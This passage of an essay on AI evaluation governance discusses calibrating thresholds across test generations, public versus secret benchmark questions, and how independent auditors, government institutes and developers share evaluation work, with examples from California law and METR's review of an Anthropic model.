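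Before the old test is retired, evaluators run both tests on the same group of models. If models that score 80% on the old test score about 45% on the new one, the threshold moves from 80% to 45% without changing how capable a model must be. This works best while models' scores are spread across the scale. Once nearly all models score 97% on the old test, few are left near 80% to show where the new threshold should be.

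### Public questions and secret questions

When a test's questions are public, anyone can repeat the test and look for mistakes. Outsiders found many of the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam this way. But developers can read the questions too, and even an honest company may collect them in its training data by accident. Keeping the test secret avoids much of this, but a wrong answer may then go unnoticed for years, and a company that fails can't easily contest the result.

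Hobbhahn and colleagues require public questions so that developers can assess their own models, and suggest hidden ones to detect overfitting. A benchmark can serve both purposes if developers use the public questions to find out roughly where their models stand and the regulator relies on the hidden ones for close cases.

Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a test's questions and publishing its procedures. In their model, releasing live questions makes the test decay faster, while an institution becomes more accountable by disclosing who writes the questions, how it checks for leaks and when it retires a test. They assume these effects rather than measure them, but both assumptions are reasonable. By this standard, if the White House kept its evaluation framework's procedures secret along with the questions, that was a poor way to protect a test.

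A regulator can also keep test questions secret only while they are in use. During that time, a few outside experts without ties to the companies could review them. Once the regulator retires the questions, it could publish them with the answers and each model's results, so that outsiders can find errors before the same authors write the next edition. Questions about weapons should stay secret even after retirement.

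### Who should run the tests

Developers can test models earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else because they have the unreleased versions, the computing power and the people who know how to get the best out of a model. They also have the strongest interest in the result, so it makes sense to have them run the first test and to give someone else the power to check it.

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can keep test questions secret. But they need access to unreleased models, which many get only if the companies agree, and they compete with those companies for staff. Ministers who want a domestic AI industry to succeed may also prefer reassuring results, so the institutes need some independence from ministers too.

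Outside auditors, by contrast, depend on AI companies for access. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, as saying evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She was behind two laws that California passed in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. The same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

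An evaluator can depend on a developer even when it isn't paid, as METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. METR (2026) did the work without pay, under an agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, and nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the findings. But when a company can edit an evaluator's summary, readers can't tell what the evaluator would have written otherwise.

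Limited access also restricts what an evaluator can conclude. That summary relied on the model's ordinary programming interface and some information from Anthropic. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to its later assessment, which used much more internal information.

Companies could pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the auditor, so that no auditor had to please the company it was examining. Separately, the law could guarantee the auditor access and let it publish its findings, minus trade secrets and dangerous details, without the company's approval. A public institute would hold the private questions and repeat some of the auditors' tests to catch mistakes.

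The American arrangements are looser. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first contracts may have to define what the auditors will check.
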